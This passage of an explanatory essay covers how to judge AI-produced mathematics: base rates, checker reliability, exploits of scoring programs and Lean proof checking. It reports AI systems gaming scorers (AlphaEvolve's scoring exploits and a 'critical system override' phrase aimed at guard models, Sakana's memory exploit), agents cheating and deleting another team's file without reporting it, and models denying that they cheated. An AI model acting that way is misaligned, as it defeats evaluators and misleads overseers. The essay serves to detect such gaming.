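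Even these figures depend on judgement. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because its only justification for an important step was a reference to "standard comparison theorems". The graders still disagreed after discussion, so the team replaced the solution with one from another run.

Aletheia did far better on easier problems. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that it answered 29 of 30 problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 96% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of its answers were right. The underlying model was a somewhat different version, but that can hardly explain the drop to 31.5% on the Erdős problems. The reliability of an approved answer depended heavily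 on the difficulty of the problem, so the base rate has to come from problems of similar difficulty, and a model's exam results are weak evidence that its answer to an open question is right.

The team also found that the model often detected flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it, which is why Aletheia checks solutions in a separate step. The team suggests this may happen because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning itself makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. The model also often made errors in references. Without web access, it cited papers that don't exist. After the team trained it to search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they don't contain.

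### Lists of problems with a proof assistant

When a model must submit its proof in Lean, a failed attempt usually produces no answer rather than a wrong one. The relevant measure is then the share of problems solved, which varies enormously with the choice of problems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in an open collection. It settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. For the fifth, the answer depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind. The agent had settled two of the three parts of the sixth, and only a variant of the seventh. Even with a strict checker, the same work could count as nine successes or four, depending on whether one counts settled statements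 or unambiguously resolved problems.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports a much higher success rate on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences. A model succeeded if it proved or disproved the Lean version of a conjecture. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100. AlphaProof Nexus, the more elaborate system of Tsoukalas and colleagues, had settled 44 of the full 492 at a similar cost. Success rates rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

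These conjectures were open, but few people had probably tried to settle them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had used Gemini to select them, instructing it to leave out famous problems and prefer good candidates for automated proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski also thinks that some of the Lean statements probably differ from the original conjectures, and that such statements tend to be easier to settle.

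The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost $10 each on average, but including its 345 failures raises the cost to about $127 per success if each failure used the full $50.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by contrast, contains 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, and only if a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%). The other four settled none, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had each solved more than 40% of the random sample from *OEIS Open*. Those two models had a larger budget here and the same kind of checker, but they did worse because the problems were harder.

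Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using varying budgets and settings. Counting all attempts, it settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It succeeded in all ten of its attempts at two of them, and in four of ten at the other three. Its 172 completed attempts at 56 others all failed. An average of 3% is therefore a poor estimate of the model's chance of solving any single problem on this list, since that chance was close to 100% on a few problems and apparently very low on most. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled, compared with about $10,000 in the original test.

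The First Proof project collected research problems whose authors had short, unpublished proofs. These problems differ from Erdős problems mainly in that a short proof was already known to exist. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions to the first ten problems correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. In a second round, referees reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That figure counts a problem as solved if any system passed, so a typical submission would be expected to pass less often.

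### Successes without failures

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which makes the rate about 9%. This rate is not comparable to the 6.5% for Aletheia, because it is a share of the problems tried, it includes partial progress, and OpenAI decided what to release.

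OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of errors less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of them, but the figure counts only errors found within a day, which is too short a time for anyone to read 722 research papers. Some of the manuscripts came with Lean code, so the risk of error also varies among them. Experts could give a better estimate by grading a random sample and reporting how many of those papers they found to be wrong.

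| Test | Problems tried | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 | 13 (2%) | Experts judged the answer right as intended |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 | 9 (2.5%) | Lean accepted a proof or disproof of a statement |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 (9%) | OpenAI released a solution or partial progress |
| *OEIS Open*, $50 each | 492 | 147 (30%) | Lean accepted a proof or disproof |
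| *FrontierMath Erdős*, $300 each | 68 | 2 (3%) | Lean accepted a proof or disproof |

OpenAI did report the number of attempts in this case. Most announcements leave it out, including OpenAI's account of its ten results in August. Terence Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "successes are announced and failures are not." He added that announcements often leave out how much computing the attempts took, how much people guided the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

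Announcing only successes would mislead readers even if every announced solution were correct. If 100 teams each try a problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts, at least one will probably succeed, but readers who see only the successes can't tell whether the success rate is 1% or 50%. Someone who then tries the same model on their own problem will probably fail, or get a wrong answer and trust it too much.

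A collection of announcements can show that a model is able to do something, but not how often it does. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates open problems that papers claim to have proved or disproved with AI, and it warns that the table shows what kinds of claims people make, not how many problems AI has solved. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires a study that fixes the problems in advance and reports the results for all of them.

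Wrong answers also take up experts' time. Feng and colleagues point out that the case for AI "accelerating science" usually omits those hours and rests on examples in which AI was faster than a person. If an expert had spent five hours checking each of Aletheia's 200 graded answers, the total would have been 1,000 hours, or 77 hours for each answer that was right as intended and 250 for each one that seemed new. An expert might solve some of the easier problems in less time than that.

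### What a checker's approval is worth

A checker can make a low success rate tolerable, but only if it rejects nearly all the wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts the 100 right ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers instead, about ten would get through, and 91% of the accepted answers would be right.

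In general, if a share p of attempts is right and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, at 2% false acceptance | At 0.1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

When the share of wrong answers a checker accepts (f) equals the share of attempts that are right (p), and both are small, an accepted answer is about as likely to be right as wrong. A search for a solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs a checker that accepts far fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000. A checker that works well on exercises, where most attempts are right, can be nearly useless in such a search.

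Sampling until a weak checker accepts an answer doesn't make that answer more trustworthy. Each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and accepted, and a 1.98% chance of being wrong and accepted. The first attempt to pass therefore again has a 1/2.98, or 34%, chance of being right, however many were rejected before it. More sampling only raises the chance of getting an accepted answer, which takes about 34 attempts on average.

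When problems vary in difficulty, sampling until the checker accepts an answer lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the rest, so the average is still 1%. With one attempt at each problem, 34% of the accepted answers are right, as before. If the model instead keeps trying each problem until the checker accepts an answer, it also gets an accepted answer to every impossible problem, and all of those are wrong. About half of the accepted answers to the solvable problems are right, so the overall share falls to 25%.

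Aletheia's run is an example of repeated attempts with an imperfect checker. Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, it returned no technically right answer for 625 problems, and for 137 of these (22%) it returned a wrong one. Its checker may still accept less than 22% of individual wrong drafts. For example, if a checker accepts 2% of wrong drafts and an agent writes 12 independent wrong drafts for a problem, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. In practice the drafts aren't independent, and revising a draft to answer the checker's objections may make it more convincing without making it correct.

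The remedy is a stricter checker or a second one that makes different mistakes. If a second check also accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently of the first, only 0.04% of wrong answers pass both, and 96% of the answers that pass both are right. But if half the wrong answers that pass the first check also pass the second, 1% of wrong answers pass both, and only 50% of the answers that pass both are right. Two copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the second case because they may share misconceptions, which also cause majority votes to fail.

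Even programs that check formal proofs can disagree. When Adamczewski ran Claude Opus 4.8's accepted proofs through a second checker, it rejected those for five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. After checking, the proofs themselves can have almost no mistakes, and the statements then become the main source of error. A perfect proof checker would have removed all 137 wrong answers from Aletheia's 200, but only 13 of the remaining 63 (21%) answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

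## Whether the solution does what was asked

An output can be correct and still not be what the person wanted, like the 50 answers from Aletheia that were technically right but didn't address the intended question. The risk is greatest when a system searches for the highest score, because a score only approximates what the person wants, and a long search is likely to find an output that scores well without being what they want.

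### Why searches find loopholes

Suppose honest attempts at a task score at most 90, but one attempt in 5,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring program and gets 100. The chance that at least one attempt exploits the flaw is 0.2% in ten attempts and 86% in 10,000. If one does, a search that returns its highest-scoring attempt will return an exploit. More attempts therefore make this kind of search more likely to return an exploit, which isn't true of a search that stops at the first answer a checker accepts. Systems like AlphaEvolve, which build new attempts on the best earlier ones, can also copy the exploit into later attempts.

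A solution that exploits a loophole can get the same score as an ingenious one. Both may beat every earlier attempt, and both surprise the person who set the task, who would have closed the loophole if they had thought of it. They differ in how they got the score, so a useful test is whether the person who set the task would accept the solution if they saw how it worked.

Researchers had this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects stories about programs and simulated creatures evolved by computer through variation and selection. In one, a system had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output list was in order. The system made the program return an empty list, which is always in order. Such stories rarely reached the scientific literature, because researchers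 usually fixed the bug and moved on.

### AlphaEvolve's scoring programs

In a blog post about the 67 problems, Tao (2025) called AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's scoring programs. In one of the problems, Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it would show that the answer is no. The first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the program treated their distances as equal.

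The published version of the score divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If two neighbouring corners are a millionth of the polygon's width apart, this multiplies the error by a trillion. With this version, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

On another problem, AlphaEvolve scored better than a proven optimum, which no valid solution can do. The problem is to find the smallest number of triangles that a network of dots joined by lines can contain, given its share of all possible lines. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and the scoring program plotted each as a point, with its share of lines on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. The program then joined neighbouring points with straight segments and measured the area underneath, and AlphaEvolve's task was to minimise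 that area. But the true curve of the minimum share of triangles bulges upwards in places, and a straight segment passes below the bulge. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the segments cut off as much area as possible.

Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake because they knew the optimum. On an open problem, the same score would have looked like a new record. They replaced the segments with lines that provably never dip below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the right answer.

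Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range each number must lie in. He also recommends scores that assume the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain. The team used such a score for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall in between, so the team's program counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found one with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

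Strict scoring takes longer. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast program that rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. The fast program can rank the attempts in a search, as long as the exact program checks the top-ranked one.

A flawed score can also undervalue an honest solution. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for a logic puzzle with three guards, some of whom lie, and three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. It soon found questions that logically guarantee the $110. But cheap language models played the guards and often misunderstood the complicated questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to answer truthfully, and this trick earned the full $110 every time.

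### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

Outside readers soon tested the kernels. One found that they made a program three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. In a statement quoted in *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company apologised and said it had made the evaluation stricter and was revising its paper and results.

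Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such an exploit can work on the group's own set of kernel-writing tasks. A scoring program runs a trusted kernel, then runs the new kernel and compares the two outputs. If the new kernel does nothing, the scoring program may read its "output" from memory that still holds the trusted kernel's answer. The outputs then match, and the new kernel looks extremely fast because it did no work.

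Sakana's search favoured fast kernels, so even a rare flaw of this kind could end up among its best results. When skipping work raises the score, the highest scores most need checking. The correction does not mean that every kernel was bad, and Import AI still considered some of the results impressive.

### A permitted route that counted as a failure

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good solution because the test's designers hadn't foreseen it. This happened to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, on a test called τ²-bench. In one part, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and has to follow the airline's written rules. These forbid changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, so the designers expected the model to refuse such requests. Claude found that passengers could upgrade to a higher cabin and that the rules allowed changes to tickets in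 that cabin, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights.

Anthropic's announcement, quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, discusses it under the heading "Policy loophole discovery". Both descriptions are reasonable, because whether the person who set the task would accept the solution depends on who that person is and why the rule exists.

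The passenger would obviously accept this solution. The airline might too, if it forbids changes to make people who want flexibility pay for a better ticket, since this passenger did pay. But the passenger could also upgrade, change the flights and then move back to the cheap cabin. If the airline refunded the difference, the rule would have almost no effect, and the airline would probably object. The airline could also honour the first passenger's change and then forbid the same workaround for everyone else, so rewriting a rule doesn't prove that the earlier solution was illegitimate.

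The system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports a second route, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from changing a ticket. Both routes lowered the model's score. When Anthropic reworded the policy to state that it was meant to prevent any path to a change, the model followed that intention and stopped using both routes. Under the original wording, the upgrade was a real solution for a passenger willing to pay, and the test was wrong to count it as a failure.

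Tests often contain mistakes. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks in an earlier version of the airline test have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An assessor should therefore read what a strong model did before concluding that it failed a task.

### How often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave results for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in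 storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the comparison between models more trustworthy. The differences between the top models are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

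These rates don't transfer directly to other tasks, because cheating also depends on the instructions and on how easy the loophole is to find. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents read that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

A low rate of cheating also offers little protection in a large search. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 500 runs is 98%. If cheating also produces the highest score, the search will almost certainly return a cheat.

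### Testing a score

An assessor can look for loopholes in several ways. They work best together, because each misses some loopholes that another would catch.

Before the search begins, the person who sets the task should list what would not count as a solution. The delivery firm whose timetable left difficult parcels in the depot could have specified that every parcel must arrive. The list also makes it harder to dismiss an unexpected solution unfairly, because an assessor who rejects something that isn't on it has to explain why. Putting the list in the prompt reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that detailed prohibitions cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%.

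A list also misses loopholes that nobody foresaw, so having a model attack the checker first can help. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five tests of AI agents. In 323 of them (16%), leading models given only the task description could get past the checker without doing the intended task. The researchers propose alternately attacking and repairing the checker. This can catch many loopholes in advance, but a longer search may still find one that the attacks missed.

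Testing a solution on inputs that the search never used shows whether it works more generally. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that, for every n, covers an n-by-n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving exactly one square free in each row and column. They scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal for perfect squares but unreliable for other values, which a few tests on those values would reveal. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures reward hacking in the same way, by evaluating programs on tasks that the agent could not see.

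New inputs don't help if the scoring program is faulty. A kernel that does nothing could pass on any input, because the scoring program would compute the right answer each time and leave it in memory. And if the solution is a single object, such as a polygon, there are no other inputs to try.

A second scoring program can catch such faults, especially if someone writes it from the task description without looking at the first. On a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the total area with a geometry library and checked it by sampling many points. For kernels, the second program could clear the memory before each run. But a second program can't correct a bad definition of the score. In the problem about networks, another program that joined the points with straight segments would have calculated the same impossible area.

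To catch that kind of mistake, the assessor should read the solution itself and, for an agent, the log of its actions, which may show that it looked up the answer or changed the tests. The model's own account is not enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

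Readers can miss things too, particularly in long logs. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and models can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to search agents' logs for cheating. In its own review, people confirmed every reported case that an automated tool had found, but NIST notes that the tool may have missed others.

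An unusually large improvement is a reason to inspect a solution more closely, and a score beyond a known limit means something is wrong. For example, a kernel that has to read 4 gigabytes of data on a chip that can read 2,000 gigabytes a second needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be a mistake.

But a surprising score may also be right. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The results suggested that more pairs would work. When they examined the polynomials AlphaEvolve had used, they realised they had overlooked the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They proposed two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

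Small improvements can be misleading too. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on the constant in Erdős's minimum overlap problem by only 0.000003, and a rounding error of that size would have looked the same. The smaller the improvement, the more precisely the assessor has to calculate the score.

If any of these checks finds a loophole, repairing the scoring program may not be enough, because later attempts can copy the cheat. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Whoever runs the search should therefore delete the cheat and everything built on it from the shared record, and restart with agents that have not seen it.

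## Checking a proof

Once an assessor knows that a proof addresses the right question, they have to check whether it is correct. The main methods differ in how much effort they take and in what an assessor can conclude when a proof passes.

| Method | Effort | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the answer itself | Often seconds of computing | The answer has the required property |
| Review by other models | Minutes to hours | The models found no mistake |
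| Review by experts | Hours to months | The experts found no mistake |
| Checking a formal proof | Minutes to hours of computing, plus the time it takes to read the statement | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

### Answers that anyone can test

A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so if a model supplies one, an assessor can test it directly and ignore the argument that led to it.

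The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a recent case. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n using only addition and multiplication. One such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian matrix gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. The first output changes at rate 1 with x and at rate 2y with y, while the second changes at rates 0 and 1. The matrix's determinant is therefore 1 × 1 − 2y × 0, which is 1 at every point.

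If the determinant is not zero, the map sends different points that are very close together to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place, and another polynomial map reverses it. In the example, the reverse map takes (u, v) to (u − v², v).

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes it as a map of degree 7 on lists of three numbers, with a constant determinant, that sends different points to the same place. To check it, the assessor first computes the determinant. The matrix has nine entries of degree at most 6, so the determinant has degree at most 18 and up to 1,330 coefficients, all of which must cancel except the constant term. The assessor then applies the map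 to the two colliding points and compares the results. Neither step is enough alone. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x², y) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but it is not a counterexample because its determinant, 2x, varies.

A computer algebra program can do both steps exactly in moments. Even one spot check could give strong evidence that the determinant is constant. If someone picks a point at random, drawing each coordinate from a million whole numbers, a non-constant determinant would have at most an 18 in a million chance of having the same value there as at the origin.

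Researchers verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day. The counterexample refutes the conjecture for every n from 3 upwards, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open for n = 2, the case experts care about most.

Another result from that summer is just as easy to test. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. The smallest has 668 rows, so checking it means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, or about 149 million pairs of entries. A laptop can do this in about a second.

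Most theorems can't be tested this way. For instance, the sets of points that beat Erdős's grid in the unit distance problem are far too large to write down, so people had to check the argument.

### Review by experts

The unit distance proof was quick to check for two reasons. Its hardest ingredients were theorems that number theorists had already published, so a reader mainly had to confirm that the model had applied them correctly and that the steps between them worked. The reader OpenAI asked, Daniel Litt, also knew the theory behind the proof already, while a specialist in point sets would have had to learn it first. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which is further evidence for the result.

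A long manuscript can take much longer to check. Heinz Hopf asked in 1947 whether one can cover the six-dimensional sphere with complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. In August 2026 Alpöge released a manuscript of 108 pages that constructs a way to do it. He had directed an unreleased Claude model, which generated the text. Philip Engel wrote a self-contained exposition, and Boris Alexeev formalised the proof in Lean. Still, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reported in November that experts considered the construction plausible and were continuing to examine it.

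The First Proof trial shows that experts can disagree about a proof even when the statement is known to be true. The eleven mathematicians who set its first ten problems already had proofs. Yet *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives only an approximate number of correct solutions for OpenAI's model, and its number for Aletheia is based on majority votes.

Checking a proof is difficult partly because a written proof always leaves some steps to the reader, and readers differ on how many it may leave out. Five mathematicians disagreed about Aletheia's first solution to Erdős problem 1051 for this reason.

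A vote is a poor way to settle such a dispute, because one reader may have found a real gap that all the others missed. It is better to ask the reader who objects to name the exact step, and then ask someone to write that step out in full. The attempt will either answer the objection or show that the majority was wrong to accept the proof as it stood.

Some mistakes in a proof are also harder to notice when the statement is known to be true. An expert who reads a proof of a doubtful statement may look for a counterexample and find one, which shows that the proof is wrong somewhere. In First Proof, no counterexample existed, so the assessors could reject a bad proof only by finding the bad step. The authors' proofs helped the assessors less when a model used a different approach.

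### Review by other models

A model can review a proof quickly, so it makes sense to try this before an expert spends days checking the proof. Review can also help a model while it is still writing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof. Rethlas, a system in which GPT-5.5 alternately writes a proof and reviews it, produced a correct one in 44 minutes.

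Asking more models, or asking the same one again, may not be enough to find an error in a proof. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra reviewed a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, and found no error in 12 rounds. If each round had an independent 20% chance of finding an existing error, there would be a 93% chance of finding it in at least one round. OSVerify, a system built for reviewing proofs, found an error even though it used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

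OSVerify uses one agent to propose possible errors and another to test whether they are real. This lets the first agent flag steps readily without leaving the reader with many false alarms. If a proof has 500 sound steps and the first agent wrongly flags 1% of them, each review produces five false alarms. If the second agent rejects nine in ten of those, the reader sees, on average, one false alarm every two reviews.

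With GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 manuscripts from OpenAI's October release. These examples come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, whose author selected them and works on these systems. They therefore show that a well-organised review can catch errors other models miss, but not how often.

A model's objection to a proof is more useful than its approval because it points to a particular step that a person can check. If the objection is mistaken, checking it wastes a little time at worst. Approval doesn't point to anything to check, and the reviewing model may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the proof. For example, Aletheia's built-in reviewer approved 137 answers to Erdős problems that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

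An assessor can plant errors in correct proofs to measure how many a reviewing model misses. If the model finds 12 out of 20, it misses about 40% of errors of that type. It may miss a larger share of the errors a strong model makes, because planted errors tend to be cruder.

### The four questions about a Lean proof

Formalisation used to be the most laborious way to check a proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years of human effort. The proof has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean.

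A formal proof can appear before a readable one. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how researchers now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up properly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result on fluid equations because Lean had not finished checking it.

Anyone who receives such a proof has to judge what "checked in Lean" means. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Buzzard has led a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

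### Does the statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

Lean still compiles the statement, because a false statement can be well formed. It would reject any attempted proof, so someone would soon notice this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

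In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a test of whether the sum of the primes minus the even number is zero. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and 3 and 3 pass the test for 20. His statement was therefore easy to prove, and six separate proof checkers accepted the proof. He then checked 3 and 3 against 999,998 even numbers, starting from 6, and the pair had the right sum only for 6.

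A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with the original in a few minutes. But a statement also depends on the definitions of its terms. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have checked, but it doesn't yet cover all of mathematics. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

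The company Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on definitions contained in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. These definitions cover all 26 sporadic groups, which are exceptions that fit no general pattern, and most of which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

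His reasoning is sound for many mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no proof would exist. But it fails for a mistake that makes the list cover too many groups. If one entry accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivial.

An assessor can look for such mistakes without reading every line by asking for small consequences with known answers. For the faulty Goldbach statement, asking for two primes that add up to 20 is enough. For a sporadic group, the assessor could have a model prove in Lean that the defined group has the right number of elements.

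Sometimes the Lean code is correct but covers less than the paper. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. Still, a reader who sees a paper with a successful Lean check could easily assume that the check covers the paper's main theorem.

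Smaller projects have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website written by AI agents, applies Buzzard's questions to the site's 26 Lean files. The agents found and corrected 13 descriptions that claimed more than the files proved.

### Does the code compile?

Lean checks the proofs in code when it compiles the code. Someone other than the author should compile it, because until then readers have only the author's word that the check succeeded.

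Very long code can be difficult to compile. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

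Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had compiled under earlier releases but failed, unchanged, under the current one. The agents repaired both without changing any statement. A proof may therefore fail to compile only because the reader has the wrong version, so authors should say which one they used.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

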